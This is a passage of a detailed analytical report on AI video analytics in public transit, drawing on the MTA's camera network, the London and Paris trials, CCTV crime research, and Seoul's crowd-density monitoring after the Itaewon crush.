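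The inspections have a poor history too. The New York State Comptroller reviewed all 223 cameras at ten stations and found that transit staff had missed 31% of the expected maintenance visits between January 2014 and September 2016. In the later audit that prompted the MTA's count of 15,000, Comptroller DiNapoli's staff sampled 1,187 pieces of security equipment. The agency had scheduled no maintenance for 14% of them, and it had no record of completion for 67% of the maintenance it had scheduled. Audacy reported this as 67% of equipment having an uncertain status, but missing paperwork doesn't mean that a camera is broken. The repair records are more worrying, because one camera system that was supposed to be fixed within three days took more than a year.

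The same audit suggests what AI alerts might be like without working video. The MTA uses alarms, cameras and card readers to detect people entering tunnels from the ends of platforms. These produced 164,649 alarms in the six months to February 7, 2023, or about one every 97 seconds, according to BK Reader's *DiNapoli*. Auditors looked at 80 of them and found that either there was no live video or the cameras weren't working when they visited. DiNapoli also recommended making employees use their ID cards when they enter and leave tunnels, which suggests that the MTA's own workers set off many of the alarms. Staff who receive alarms this often and can't see the scene have little choice but to ignore most of them.

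### Recorded video and live video

The record-only cameras save their video on a nearby device, and somebody retrieves it if a crime occurs. New York City Transit keeps most video for 30 days, or 14 days for the small movable cameras it can put up wherever there is power, according to Crichlow.

The MTA has not published how many of its cameras only record and how many also send live video. Kemper said in April 2025 that people viewed 35% to 40% of the cameras in the subway network in real time. He probably meant that people could view them, since watching even 6,000 cameras at once would take 600 people with ten screens each. When Albert asked in December 2025 what share of the MTA's cameras could be viewed live, Lieber promised to answer him later.

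If Kemper's percentage refers to the 16,000 station cameras, between 5,600 and 6,400 are live. That is only slightly more than the roughly 5,500 that streamed in 2022, so most of the cameras added since then would only record. The number would be twice as high if he included the cameras in subway cars, but the lower estimate seems more plausible because Hochul had said that nobody would monitor the train cameras live. In April 2026 the MTA listed expanding its "real-time capabilities" as a next step, which also suggests that a large part of the network is not live.

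Real-time analysis can't work with video that stays on a recorder until somebody collects it. The MTA could connect the recording cameras to a network and run the software on central servers. Technicians could then update the software in one place, and many cameras could share a processor. Alternatively, the MTA could put a small computer beside each camera to analyze the video there and send only an alert and a short clip, an approach often called edge processing. A ten-second clip at 4 megabits per second is about 5 megabytes, small enough for an ordinary cellular connection. But the MTA would then have to power, cool and repair thousands of computers in stations, where it has had trouble maintaining the cameras.

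### How much data this involves

Suppose each camera sends 4 megabits of video per second, a reasonable rate for a high-definition security camera, and the software examines five images per second from each. For the 15,000 station cameras:

- 15,000 × 4 megabits = 60,000 megabits, or 60 gigabits, per second;
- 15,000 × 5 images × 86,400 seconds = about 6.5 billion images per day.

The same assumptions give very different loads depending on which cameras the MTA means:

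| Cameras | Number | Gigabits per second | Images per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Station cameras that are probably live | 6,000 | 24 | 2.6 billion |
| All station cameras in the request | 15,000 | 60 | 6.5 billion |
| Subway cars and buses | 85,000 | 340 | 36.7 billion |

The total of 60 gigabits per second averages about 127 megabits per second at each of the 472 stations, which a fiber-optic connection can easily carry. If one processor can run a small detector on 1,000 images per second, 75 processors could handle all 15,000 cameras. For stations, connecting the cameras and checking the alerts would probably be harder than supplying the computing power.

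Live video is harder to send from trains. A subway car has about 2.5 cameras on average, so a ten-car train would produce around 100 megabits of video per second. Sending it requires a radio connection that keeps working as the train moves through tunnels and passes from one antenna to the next, while other trains compete for the same capacity. If the connection drops for thirty seconds, the control room receives that video late or not at all.

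The MTA could avoid most of this by analyzing the video on the train, but the computer would have to withstand vibration and heat and fit into a car with little spare room. The images are also harder to analyze because the light changes abruptly when a train leaves a tunnel and scenery moves past the windows. The older background-subtraction method would do especially badly under these conditions.

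A system that only has to warn somebody on the same train is simpler. In the plan Khalifeh reported in November 2026, a camera at the front of the train alerts the operator to hazards ahead. That alert does not need to leave the train, but a report of an unattended bag in the seventh car has to reach somebody who can act on it.

### How well people watch screens

*CCTV: Making It Work* (1998), a report for the British Home Office by Emma Wallace and Chris Diffley, describes a test of how well people watching monitors could spot a person carrying an umbrella. They detected 85% of the targets with one monitor, 74% with four, 58% with six and 53% with nine. The participants knew exactly what to look for, so a real operator would probably do worse at spotting a threat that nobody had described beforehand.

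Experience may not help people much in monitoring video. In *Pirate Stealth or Inattentional Blindness?* (2014), Erika Näsholm, Sarah Rohlfing and James Sauer had 84 infantry personnel and 87 civilians monitor security video in which something unexpected happened in plain sight. Two-thirds failed to notice it. The miss rate was 55% when the event was relevant to their task and 79% when it was irrelevant. The soldiers had no clear advantage over the civilians.

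AI would change what people look at but wouldn't remove the problem. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did, apparently because they had got used to answering "no."

A person who reviews AI alerts could be in much the same position. If reviewers dismissed 30% of the correct alerts in the earlier gun example, the whole system would catch about 63% of the guns instead of 90%. A trial of the software alone would not measure this effect. Reviewers of short clips might do better than volunteers in a laboratory, and the MTA could test them by mixing staged incidents into the alerts.

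### Whether cameras reduce crime

When the MTA finished installing cameras in its stations in 2021, it said they had helped reduce major felonies by 20.6% over the first eight months of that year. The cameras' effect can't be determined from those figures because the pandemic had changed how many people used the subway, the police were also making more arrests, and the agency had no comparison group of similar stations without cameras.

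*The Effects of Surveillance Cameras on Crime* (2015), by the economist Mikael Priks, has a better design. Stockholm's subway stations got cameras at different times, so Priks could compare changes in crime at stations that had just received cameras with changes at stations that didn't have them yet. This comparison removes the effects of systemwide changes, such as a recession or a citywide police campaign. Cameras reduced crime by about 25% at stations in the city center, but Priks found no clear effect elsewhere. Planned crimes such as pickpocketing and robbery fell, but assaults did not, and some of the crime moved to nearby areas.

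The broadest evidence comes from *CCTV Surveillance for Crime Prevention* (2019), a systematic review of 40 years of research by Eric Piza, Brandon Welsh and colleagues. The review included only studies that measured crime before and after cameras were installed, both in the area with cameras and in a comparable area without them. Across 76 evaluations, crime fell by 13% in areas with cameras relative to the comparison areas. The effect was largest in parking lots, at 37%. The review found no significant effect on violent crime, and the few studies of public transportation were inconclusive.

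Piza and colleagues also found larger effects where people actively monitored the cameras than where the cameras only recorded. This is the best evidence in this research for making more of the MTA's cameras viewable live, and it gives some indirect support to automated alerts. But places that pay for active monitoring often add other measures, such as better lighting or more police, and the review found that combining cameras with other measures also went with larger reductions. None of this research tested whether AI alerts can substitute for a person watching. The results on violence are also discouraging for the MTA, since weapons are a high priority for it.

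Cameras can still help solve crimes that they fail to prevent. Matthew Ashby, in *The Value of CCTV Surveillance Cameras as an Investigative Tool* (2017), analyzed 251,195 crimes on British railways from 2011 to 2015. Investigators had video in 45% of cases and found it useful in 29%. For most types of crime, police were significantly more likely to solve cases with useful video. Some of that difference may arise because crimes in open, well-lit places are easier both to film and to solve. Investigators can use recordings even if nobody watched the video live, and the MTA already has cameras in every station and subway car.

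## 2022 to 2025: trials in London and Paris

Transport for London (TfL) was testing AI video analysis three years before the MTA asked firms what their software could do. Its trial ran at Willesden Green, a working Underground station in northwest London, from October 2022 to the end of September 2023. French police and transit operators ran their own trial in 2024, around the Paris Olympics. The transit operators in both cities used their existing cameras, and together the two trials covered most of the MTA's list.

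### The year at Willesden Green

In February 2024, *Wired* reported on the London trial, using documents TfL had released under freedom-of-information law. The fullest account is TfL's own end-of-trial review, *Smart Stations*.

TfL deliberately chose a small station, Willesden Green. Network Rail, which runs Britain's national rail infrastructure, had already tried similar technology at Waterloo, and TfL learned from that work that a large central station was difficult for the engineers and that new cameras added a huge cost. Willesden Green had many passengers, few staff and analog cameras about 20 years old. A processor at the station analyzed video from 24 cameras and sent alerts to a dashboard, which supervisors could open on a desktop computer or an iPad. The system blurred faces, did not use facial recognition, and kept images of incidents for 14 days.

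TfL started with 77 possible uses and cut them to 11 groups:

- counts of people entering and leaving;
- people entering closed platforms or passing the gates at platform ends;
- possible signs of a suicide risk, such as sitting on a bench for over ten minutes, loitering, leaning over the platform edge, or standing beyond the yellow line for over 30 seconds;
- wheelchairs, strollers and bulky luggage;
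- weapons, aggression, smoking, and unfolded bikes or e-scooters;
- people or animals on the track;
- people on the floor;
- litter and wet floors;
- unattended items, and animals without a lead;
- passengers stuck at the gates or stairs;
- fare evasion.

The list doesn't include a detector for dangerous crowding. TfL counted people passing through the station but didn't measure how tightly they were packed, so the trial can't help the MTA detect its main example of unsafe behavior.

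The system produced over 44,000 alerts in the year. About 19,000 went to supervisors as they happened, or roughly 55 a day. TfL kept the other 25,000 for later analysis, mostly because it had agreed with the unions not to send staff live alerts about fare evaders, who might turn violent. These are the main counts:

| Detector | Alerts |
|---|---|
| Fare evasion | over 26,000 |
| Closed platforms and platform-end gates | over 7,000 |
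| Standing beyond the yellow line | 2,194 |
| Sitting on a bench | 1,953 |
| Unfolded bikes and e-scooters | 644 |
| Loitering in a safeguarding area | 433 |
| Stranded passengers | 127 |
| Unattended items | 76 |
| Raised arms | 66 |
| Wheelchairs | 59 |
| Leaning over the platform edge | 39 |
| Weapons | 6 |

The counts include alerts that TfL staff set off while testing and training the system. They are also slightly inconsistent, since the fare evasion alerts alone outnumber the 25,000 alerts that supposedly never went to supervisors.

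If each of New York's 472 stations produced 55 live alerts a day, staff would receive about 26,000. But most of the London alerts were for things the MTA did not specifically ask about, such as people sitting on benches.

### Errors and useless alerts

The London software could not distinguish a folding bike from an ordinary one, or an e-scooter from a child's scooter, and TfL eventually switched off both detectors. The software also reported children who followed their parents through the ticket gates as fare evaders, and these reports spiked at school travel times. TfL fixed this by excluding anyone shorter than the gate from the tailgating alerts, presumably including older children who should have paid.

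Other alerts were correct but not useful. The litter detector was very accurate at finding newspapers and paper cups, but its alerts annoyed staff so much that TfL disabled it. The system also sent an alert whenever a driver walked through one platform gate after emptying a train, until TfL dropped that gate from the trial. Night supervisors asked TfL to turn off all alerts except the one for a person on the track while the station was closed, because they already knew who was in the building.

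According to TfL, staff marked only 1% of alerts as invalid, but they probably didn't use the "invalid" button consistently, so the figure probably overstates the system's precision. One percent of 19,000 alerts is 190, and the bike and scooter detector alone produced 644, so many of them false that TfL gave up on it. Staff acknowledged 63% of the alerts in the crime category, which was mostly bikes and scooters, so they should have had a few hundred to reject from that source alone. Staff could also mark an alert as valid but needing no action, and may have chosen that option when they were busy.

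Using the dashboard was voluntary, and 25 supervisors and managers chose to. They acknowledged over 60% of the live alerts, but the number fell toward the end of the trial. Some supervisors responded hours or days late, which skewed the average response time so much that TfL set the system to acknowledge alerts automatically after an hour. Staff acknowledged only 36% of alerts in the suicide-risk group, where a quick response matters most.

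The equipment had several ordinary failures, even though it was at one small station that the delivery team visited often. A fire-panel test cut the power and revealed that the backup supply had not been installed as planned. One of the two graphics processors stopped working. A router used up the data allowance on its SIM card, which took the system offline for several days. In September 2022, shortly before the launch, a video encoder overloaded the processor by sending about 4 million frames in ten minutes instead of the expected 330,000.

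### How TfL tested for aggression and weapons

TfL wanted to detect aggression but did not have enough training data, so it used a detector for raised arms instead, reasoning that aggressive people often raise their arms. But people also raise their arms to wave, and they can threaten staff without raising them. TfL also pointed out a more sensible use. Staff who felt threatened and couldn't reach a radio could raise both arms to call for help. The detector sent 66 alerts. TfL recorded no workplace violence at the station during the trial, so there was no real attack on staff to check the detector against.

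To test weapon detection, a British Transport Police firearms officer carried a handgun and a machete around the closed station. TfL wrote that it was "pleased with the results," considering the quality of the images. It did not report how many times the officer walked past a camera or how many of those passes produced an alert. The detector generated six alerts, and TfL also said there were no reported weapon alerts or incidents, so the six presumably came from the officer.

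This test would be weak evidence even with the numbers, because TfL used its simulations to train the detectors as well as to check them. Software trained on staged scenes in one ticket hall should do well on more staged scenes in the same hall. Testing in an empty station also removed the crowds, bags and coats that make a gun hard to see.

TfL also did not report how many of the 76 alerts for unattended items were correct or estimate how many bags the system missed. It called the results promising and said they had led staff to investigate when needed.

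### What TfL did next

After six months, TfL extended the trial and concentrated on fare evasion. It unblurred the faces of suspected evaders so that inspectors could link several incidents to one person and wait for that person at the usual time. Staff were to match people by eye, starting from reports filed by colleagues at the gates, but those colleagues filed only a handful, too few to build a single case. TfL had still dropped one of its original privacy commitments within a year, for a purpose unrelated to weapons or suicide.

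Enfield Dispatch's *TfL considers using AI to improve passenger safety on platforms* describes a later, narrower TfL trial at Custom House, on the Docklands Light Railway in east London. The software looks only for people and objects on the rails, has to ignore moving trains, and alerts staff in a control center. TfL was exploring other sites for similar trials. The MTA took a similar approach to track intrusion in 2026.

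### What France permitted

France needed a law before its operators could do anything similar. In July 2022 its data-protection regulator, the CNIL, said that only a specific law could authorize the police to analyze live video of public places in this way. Parliament provided one on May 19, 2023, as part of preparations for the Olympics. Article 10 of the law allowed the software until March 31, 2025, and only to protect sporting, recreational and cultural events at particular risk of terrorism or serious harm to people. It covered the venues, their surroundings, and the public transit serving them. The prefect, who represents the national government locally, had to approve each use, for at most a month at a time.

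A decree that August listed the eight types of event that the software could report:

1. abandoned objects;
2. the presence or use of weapons;
3. a person or vehicle going against the normal direction of travel;
4. a person or vehicle in a forbidden or sensitive area;
5. a person on the ground after a fall;
6. crowd movement, such as a sudden rush;
7. too many people in one place;
8. the start of a fire.

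The law banned facial recognition, other biometric identification, and linking the software to other systems that hold personal data. An alert could draw an operator's attention to a camera, but it could not by itself justify a decision about anybody. The software could not be used to find the owner of an abandoned bag. France had settled in advance several things that the MTA left open, including the list of behaviors.

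The Paris police, the Paris transit operator RATP, the national railway SNCF and the city of Cannes took part in the French experiment. The interior ministry chose the suppliers after tests on prepared footage. Wintics supplied the police, RATP and SNCF, and Videtics supplied Cannes. The ministry also chose Chapvision for a region where nobody ran a trial. The French results are therefore mostly about Wintics's product. At its largest, the experiment involved about 800 cameras, 70 places and some 30 events. It cost a little under €900,000.

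The law also required an evaluation, the Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025), often called the Vigouroux report after the committee's chair, Christian Vigouroux. The committee had 13 seats for independent members, including legislators and experts in technology and civil liberties, and 10 for the users and government services involved, among them the police, RATP and SNCF.

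### The results by type of event

The operators recorded whether each alert was correct, so precision can be calculated for several of the eight types. The police figures below are based on the assumption that the police's "detections" include false alarms.

| Event | Operator and period | Alerts | Correct | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden area | RATP, Olympics | 1,546 | 1,222 | 79% |
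| Forbidden area | SNCF, six events | 893 | 660 | 74% |
| Wrong direction | Paris police, Paralympics | 21 | 21 | 100% |
| Crowd density | Paris police, Paralympics | 401 | 359 | 90% |
| Crowd density | RATP, Olympics | 346 | 305 | 88% |
| Crowd density | SNCF, Olympics | 5 | 5 | 100% |
| Crowd movement | Paris police, Paralympics | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| Start of a fire | Paris police, Paralympics | 7 | 4 | 57% |
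| Abandoned objects | RATP, Olympics | 193 | 42 | 22% |
| Abandoned objects | SNCF, six events | 629 | 206 | 33% |

Detecting **entry into forbidden areas and movement in the wrong direction** worked best and was the most useful. SNCF detected people crossing the tracks and people entering off-limits areas to urinate. Many of the errors occurred because a camera flattens the scene, so the head and shoulders of someone standing safely on a platform can overlap the track in the picture. Passengers getting on and off trains also caused false alarms for SNCF, because at first it was hard to separate the outline of a train from the forbidden area around it. At Vaires-sur-Marne, an Olympic site east of Paris, wind-blown branches, animals and insects caused many more.

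**Crowd density.** The alerts had high precision, but operators had often set a high threshold, such as more than ten people packed more tightly than five per square meter. None of the alerts led to an intervention. The Comité d'évaluation noted that places that get this crowded usually have staff who can see it for themselves. The software also had trouble counting people who stood very close together, as they do in the crowds it was meant to detect. On July 30, 2024, when the Gare de Lyon had crowd problems, none of the cameras that SNCF had set up for density detection covered the affected area.

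The trials produced too few crowd-movement alerts to show whether the software can be trusted to detect a stampede. RATP set the speed threshold so high that it received no alerts during the Olympics, after receiving one at an earlier Taylor Swift concert. SNCF reported only two alerts, so the 100% precision is weak evidence. The software could mistake a group walking calmly in the same direction for a rush.

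Detecting abandoned objects was the task the transit operators wanted most. SNCF has to set up security perimeters around an average of 14,000 abandoned objects a year, and RATP reported that the number on its network rose by 263% from 2019 to 2023. But of SNCF's 270 alerts during the Olympics, 168 were false, including 94 for station furniture and 35 for things like puddles and reflections. Of the 102 correct alerts, 81 were for cleaning equipment, which left 21 that SNCF considered relevant, or 8% of the total. The software also sometimes reported people sitting still, particularly homeless people, as objects. Like the 2005 method, it worked well mainly when the area around a bag was empty, which is rare in a busy station.

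Only Cannes tried weapon detection, because Wintics judged its own software not good enough and left the feature out. At the film festival in May 2024, the Videtics software produced false alarms for outstretched arms and for a person scratching their nose, and it missed some police officers' guns held close to the body. Later that year, with lower cameras and better settings, it detected the weapons of soldiers on patrol but still confused guns with strollers and bag straps. Officers went to check only one alert, which was for a blunt katana that somebody had won at a fair.

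Fall and fire detection both did badly. The Paris police dropped fall detection during setup because the software confused people with any object of similar size. In Cannes, it once flagged the sidewalk as a person on the ground. The fire detectors reacted to car lights, illuminated signs and sunsets reflected in fountains.

SNCF's figures are less reliable than they look. It also reported that more than 80% of its 989 Olympic alerts were correct. With 168 false alarms for objects alone, fewer than 30 could have been about forbidden areas. If the six events in the table include the Olympics, as they seem to, the other 200 or so false alarms about forbidden areas would have to come from only 179 alerts at the other events, which is impossible. The broad pattern still holds, since RATP independently found the same ranking, but the exact percentages are doubtful.

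### How much the settings mattered

The results improved during the year, even though operators did not retrain the software on their own video and the contract excluded products that keep learning in use. In SNCF's 23 days of setup before the Olympics, 437 of 662 alerts were false. The share of false alerts fell once SNCF moved from setup to regular use. The Comité d'évaluation attributed the improvement to people drawing better detection zones, choosing better thresholds and working more closely with the supplier.

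During the Cannes film festival, a poorly configured system of 17 cameras produced 37,194 alerts in 13 days, about one every 30 seconds, day and night, for a single officer on duty. The officers reviewed 25,639 of them, and none required anyone to go and look. After the city raised the alert thresholds for its later events, the same officers, who had been skeptical, said they were satisfied.

In New York, a disappointing first month would not prove that a product is useless, but a good result at one carefully tuned station would not carry over to the other 471 unless someone tuned those too. SNCF spent nearly two weeks on setup before its early events, and a camera's zones need to be redrawn if someone knocks or turns it.

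Alerts from the French systems gave the operator only the camera, the time and the type of event, and did not mark the relevant part of the picture. RATP would have liked a marker, but SNCF preferred not to have one, so that its staff would examine the whole image instead of simply agreeing with the software.

### From correct alerts to interventions

During the Olympics, RATP's reviewers received 1,569 correct alerts but passed only 14 to the security control room: 11 about forbidden areas, two about objects and one about density. Fewer than one in a hundred of all alerts, including false alarms, reached the control room.

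SNCF counted three interventions during the Olympics, one during the Paralympics and three at earlier events. The Paris police counted one, at Vaires-sur-Marne, but said that 55 of their alerts during the Paralympics had prompted some action by the command room. The Comité d'évaluation judged that extremely few interventions had depended on the software, given the money and equipment involved, and called its usefulness limited but real.

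The Olympics may have been an unfair test of the software. Police, soldiers, station staff and volunteers were everywhere, so a person usually noticed a problem first. Vaires-sur-Marne was an exception, and it supports this explanation. The cameras there covered a large stretch of closed land with no permanent patrol, and officers on bicycles could reach it quickly. SNCF didn't use the software at stations where nobody could respond in time, reasoning that an alert about a person on the tracks is no use if the nearest guard is several minutes away. The MTA would also have to consider whether anyone could respond in time at stations with one agent.

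### Whether France continued

The Sénat, the upper house of the French parliament, published an assessment that found the results too limited and patchy to justify either making the system permanent or abandoning it, but saw several reasons to extend the experiment. It noted that all four users had welcomed the technology. A report from the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, also concluded that it was too early to judge the system and that an extension was justified.

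Users were understandably enthusiastic about the software, but their enthusiasm doesn't measure how well it worked. Five of six SNCF video operators wanted the trials to continue. RATP staff asked for more uses, including fight detection and tracking people without biometrics, and one employee wanted to find unlicensed street vendors. Civil-liberties groups had warned about this kind of expansion. The committee concluded that the experiment, as designed and carried out, did not violate civil liberties.

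Parliament then attached an extension of the authorization to a law on transit security, but the Constitutional Council struck it out in April 2025 because it had too little to do with the original bill. The authorization had expired on March 31, so RATP and SNCF no longer had that legal basis for analyzing live video. A later Assemblée nationale paper on the bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics in the French Alps discusses running the experiment for those Games. These parliamentary papers show a wish to restart the experiment, but they do not establish that it was lawful again by late 2026.

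### The two trials as evidence

In both countries, the people who used the system also judged its alerts. In London, a supervisor did this by pressing a button between other duties. The French operators were more systematic, and SNCF distinguished correct alerts from useful ones, but each operator wrote its own criteria. SNCF counted a bucket left by a cleaner as a technically correct detection, while another operator could count it as a false alarm. The French figures are more reliable because an outside body collected them, visited the control rooms and published the poor results.

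The evidence on missed detections has larger gaps. TfL's team watched several hours of recordings to find fare evaders that the software had missed and used them to improve the detector, but did not publish how often it missed them. SNCF compared its incident reports with its alerts and found no missed case. This is mildly reassuring, but the comparison could not reveal missed incidents that nobody reported. The Paris police did no such checks until the Comité d'évaluation asked about two patrols that had set off alerts at Vaires-sur-Marne. The police then confirmed that no other patrol had entered the zone that day, so the software had detected both patrols that did.

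The committee regretted that staff did not stage more incidents, for example by leaving bags or walking into closed areas. Such tests would have taken little effort. If an operator leaves 50 test bags at busy times and the software reports 40, its recall is about 80%, give or take 11 percentage points. Neither trial produced even a rough estimate of recall for any of the MTA's three purposes.

TfL reported that over 300 alerts led supervisors to make an extra announcement telling passengers to stand back from the platform edge. The French committee said that RATP had halved its response time after an alert, but did not give the times. Neither trial compared injuries, crimes or deaths with those at similar stations without the software, and a single station would have had too few serious incidents in one year for a meaningful comparison. Response time is more practical to measure in a small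 trial, provided someone records it before the software is installed.

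## 2022 to 2026: measuring crowds after the Seoul crush

On October 29, 2022, a crowd crush killed 159 people in a narrow, sloping alley in Itaewon, a nightlife district of Seoul. The Halloween gathering had no organizer. *We Might Be Crushed to Death* (Park, 2026) reported an investigating committee's interim finding that 11 emergency calls had led to no dispatches. People in the crowd had recognized and reported the danger, so at least part of the failure was in the response.

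Korean authorities have since changed how they detect and respond to crowding. According to *이태원 참사 4년…서울시·자치구 대응 어떻게 달라졌나* (최, 2026), Yongsan, the district that includes Itaewon, used to leave nighttime emergencies to duty staff who also had other work. In 2023 the district opened a separate control room and hired eight people to run it around the clock. A December 2022 city ordinance also lets Seoul's mayor ask subway operators to have trains skip a station.

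### Seoul's density cameras

Seoul planned to start automatic crowd counting on October 27, 2023, according to The Star's *Seoul to adopt crowd alert to avoid repeat of Halloween tragedy* (2023). Software connected to street cameras estimates the number of people per unit of area. If it detects crowding, it alerts the district's control room, and the city, fire department and police receive the same information, according to Asia Business Daily's *1st Anniversary of Itaewon Tragedy*. By October 2026, the city had 1,094 of these cameras, including 361 in the 14 areas where it expected Halloween crowds, according to 김 (2026), in *핼러윈 당일 '이태원로 전면 통제'…서울시, 인파 밀집 14곳 집중관리*. The alert goes out at five to six people per square meter.

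Some districts act earlier. *서울시 성탄절·연말연시 안전관리 강화* (smartcity.go.kr, 2022) describes a manual used in Mapo, which includes the Hongdae nightlife area. Under the manual, the district watches its cameras more closely at two to three people per square meter. At four to five, it mobilizes an emergency team and informs the police and fire departments.

Yongsan has four stages, each with its own response. Asia Business Daily's *Yongsan District Implements Four-Stage Crowd Management for a Safe Halloween in Itaewon* (2025) lists them:

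- smooth flow, which needs no special measures;
- caution, when staff encourage people to keep to the right;
- congestion, when they separate the entrances and exits of Itaewon Station by direction;
- severe congestion, when they consider emergency text messages, urging people to disperse, and having trains skip the station.

*Yongsan to deploy 2,550 personnel in Itaewon* (Jhoo, 2026) reports that the district's 2026 index used counts of passengers arriving by subway and the city's live population data, as well as camera data. Control room staff checked the video whenever a density threshold was passed. The city estimates the population of an area from mobile-phone signals. On Halloween night in 2026, it estimated that there were 120,000 to 125,000 people in Hongdae and 30,000 to 32,000 in Itaewon, according to The Korea Times' *Up to 125,000 gather in Seoul's Hongdae area on Halloween* (2026).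 Such figures help a city decide where to send staff, but it can't tell from them that one alley is full while the next is empty.

Seoul does not appear to have published figures on how accurately its cameras count people, how many false alarms they raise, or how many dangerous crowds they miss. About 150 volunteers took part in a drill before the launch, according to SCMP's *South Korea Halloween crush*, but a drill mostly tests whether an alert reaches the right people and whether they act. Years without another disaster wouldn't show how well the cameras work either, because the city's other safety measures could prevent a crush even if every camera failed. For Halloween 2026, the city assigned 3,271 people to the 14 areas, closed Itaewon's main road to vehicles and set up one-way lanes in narrow alleys, according to Lee's *AI, drones guard nightlife districts as Seoul ramps up Halloween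 safety measures* (2026).

### How a crush develops

At two people per square meter, most people can still choose where to walk. At four, each person has a 50-centimeter square, about as wide as an adult's shoulders, and touches the people around them. Someone who is pushed would normally step to regain their balance, but in a dense crowd there is no room to step, so they fall against the next person, who falls against another. *When legs and bodies synchronize* (2026) models this by treating a pedestrian's legs and upper body separately. In its simulations, waves of density travel through the crowd as people lose and regain their balance.

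Pushes in a dense crowd can add up until people no longer control their own movement. Many victims suffocate, sometimes while still standing, because the pressure on their chests keeps them from breathing in. Others fall and the crowd collapses on top of them. People at the back can't feel the pressure at the front and may keep walking forward.

Crowding can also make itself worse. Flow, the number of people who pass through each meter of a passage's width per second, is density multiplied by walking speed. Suppose people walk at 0.6 meters per second at a density of two per square meter, but shuffle at 0.1 meters per second at a density of five. A passage three meters wide then carries 3.6 people per second in the first case and only 1.5 in the second. If three people per second keep arriving, they can all get through at the lower density, but at the higher one the passage gains another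 90 people every minute. *From Crowd Dynamics to Crowd Safety* (Johansson, Helbing and colleagues, 2008) described this pattern from video of extreme crowds. Flow drops sharply, people start moving in stop-and-go waves, and density rises further until conditions become critical.

### Oscillations as a warning

Researchers can't pack people together dangerously for an experiment, so for *Emergence of collective oscillations in massive human crowds*, Gu, Guiselin and colleagues (2025) filmed the more than 5,000 people who fill a square in Pamplona, Spain, each year for the opening of the San Fermín festival. The square is about 50 meters long and 20 wide, and the team filmed from balconies in 2019, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Software detected people's heads to measure density and compared successive images to measure how each part of the crowd moved.

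The average density rose steadily to almost six people per square meter, with local peaks of nine, but the movement changed much more abruptly. At an estimated 4.0 ± 0.5 people per square meter, roughly half an hour before the opening, groups of hundreds of people began to move together. They traced loops of about 18 seconds each rather than swaying back and forth. Nobody directed the movement, and no music or other signal set its rhythm. Such a group can weigh over ten tons, so the people in it can do little to resist.

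Gu and colleagues found the same motion in recordings from the 2010 Love Parade in Duisburg, Germany, where a crush killed 21 people. The density there was about eight people per square meter.

The levels at which Korean officials act can be set beside these measurements:

| People per square meter | Side of each person's square | What happens at this density |
|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | 58–71 cm | Mapo watches its cameras more closely |
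| 4 | 50 cm | The Pamplona crowd starts to oscillate |
| 5–6 | 41–45 cm | Seoul's cameras send the automatic alert |
| 8 | 35 cm | The Love Parade crowd oscillates |
| 9 | 33 cm | Highest local density in Pamplona |

Seoul's citywide alert therefore comes after the point where people in the Pamplona crowd lost some control of their movement. That is late for a first warning, though the districts' lower alert stages partly make up for this.

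Gu and colleagues propose using the oscillations as a warning. Software would look for a regular rhythm in the video's movement, without having to detect or track anyone. The rhythm appears while people are still moving less than the width of a body, so in principle staff could act before the large movements begin.

This is promising, but it hasn't yet been tested as an alarm. The Pamplona crowd oscillated in all four years without a disaster, so the oscillation shows that a crowd has entered a dangerous state but doesn't predict a crush. The researchers also analyzed the Love Parade from recordings, after the event. The oscillation would probably be faster on a narrow subway platform, because the time for each loop grew in proportion to the width of the space. The Pamplona crowd was about 23 meters across, so a platform six meters wide would have a loop of roughly five seconds. Nobody seems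 to have checked this on a platform, where one side is a wall or another track and the other is a drop.

### From an image to people per square meter

One of the two main ways software can count a crowd is to detect each person, or each head, and add up the detections. This works well when people are spread out, but in a dense crowd most bodies are hidden, and the software may count two people as one or miss them.

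The other method is to estimate a density map. Engineers train a network on images in which someone has marked every head with a dot. They spread each dot into a small blob whose values add up to one. The network learns to produce a similar map for a new image, and adding up the values in any part of the map gives the number of people there. A person who is half hidden might contribute 0.6 instead of counting as one or zero. The total can be fairly accurate even when the software can't pick out each person.

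Dividing the count by the floor area gives only an average density, which can hide a dangerous cluster, so the software must also locate each person on the floor. In Pamplona, the researchers matched four points in the image to the same points on a satellite view, then calculated how to stretch the image so that every pixel covered a known distance.

A low camera makes this harder. In many New York stations, the ceilings are about nine feet high, or 2.7 meters. If a camera at that height films a passenger 1.7 meters tall standing five meters away, the line from the camera through the top of the passenger's head reaches the floor 13.5 meters away. Software that treated heads as points on the floor would spread the crowd over about seven times its real area and report about a seventh of the real density. Calibrating the image at head height removes most of this error, but differences in people's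 height still cause some. From a balcony 15 meters up, treating the head as a point on the floor would put the same passenger only 13% too far away.

### Accuracy on subway platforms

In the best recent test in stations, Fiorista, Abdelhalim and colleagues (*Closed-Circuit Television Data as an Emergent Data Source*, 2025) tried several methods of measuring crowds in 43,232 images from 18 existing cameras, covering seven platforms at four Washington stations. They compared the results with the transit agency's estimates of how many people were on the platform, which it reconstructs overnight from fare card and train location data.

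The most accurate method on the three platforms with enough data resembled a density map. The software marked every pixel that showed part of a person, then gave more weight to distant parts of the image, where a person covers fewer pixels. Its average error was 56 people per train arrival. In the most crowded 2% of cases, the error was about 142, using an average that gives more weight to unusual conditions. That category began at between 327 and 518 people, depending on the platform, so an error of 142 is large. The reference estimates also have errors, but much smaller ones at busy times.

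All the detection and head-counting methods counted too few people in dense scenes, which is more dangerous than counting too many. One detector never found more than 96 people in an image. Results were worse on platforms between two tracks, partly because of lower ceilings and fewer useful camera angles. On one of these platforms, the head-counting software mistook floor tiles and tracks for heads. A separate model that sorted crowding into four levels was right 63% of the time, although it never confused the lowest level with the highest. The team also warned that the best method may need to be recalibrated whenever a camera moves.

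These results measure something different from the roughly 90% precision of the density alerts in Paris, so they are not necessarily worse. An alert can be correct even if the count behind it is off by a quarter, as long as the crowd is above the threshold. The Washington study also measured the total number of people on a platform, not the density at its most crowded point.

### A delayed train

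Counting people who enter and leave an area makes a forecast possible:

people later = people now + (arrivals per minute − departures per minute) × minutes

Small errors in counting these flows add up. If 100 people arrive per minute and the software misses 5% of them, its total will be 300 too low after an hour, so the software should regularly correct the total with a fresh count from the image.

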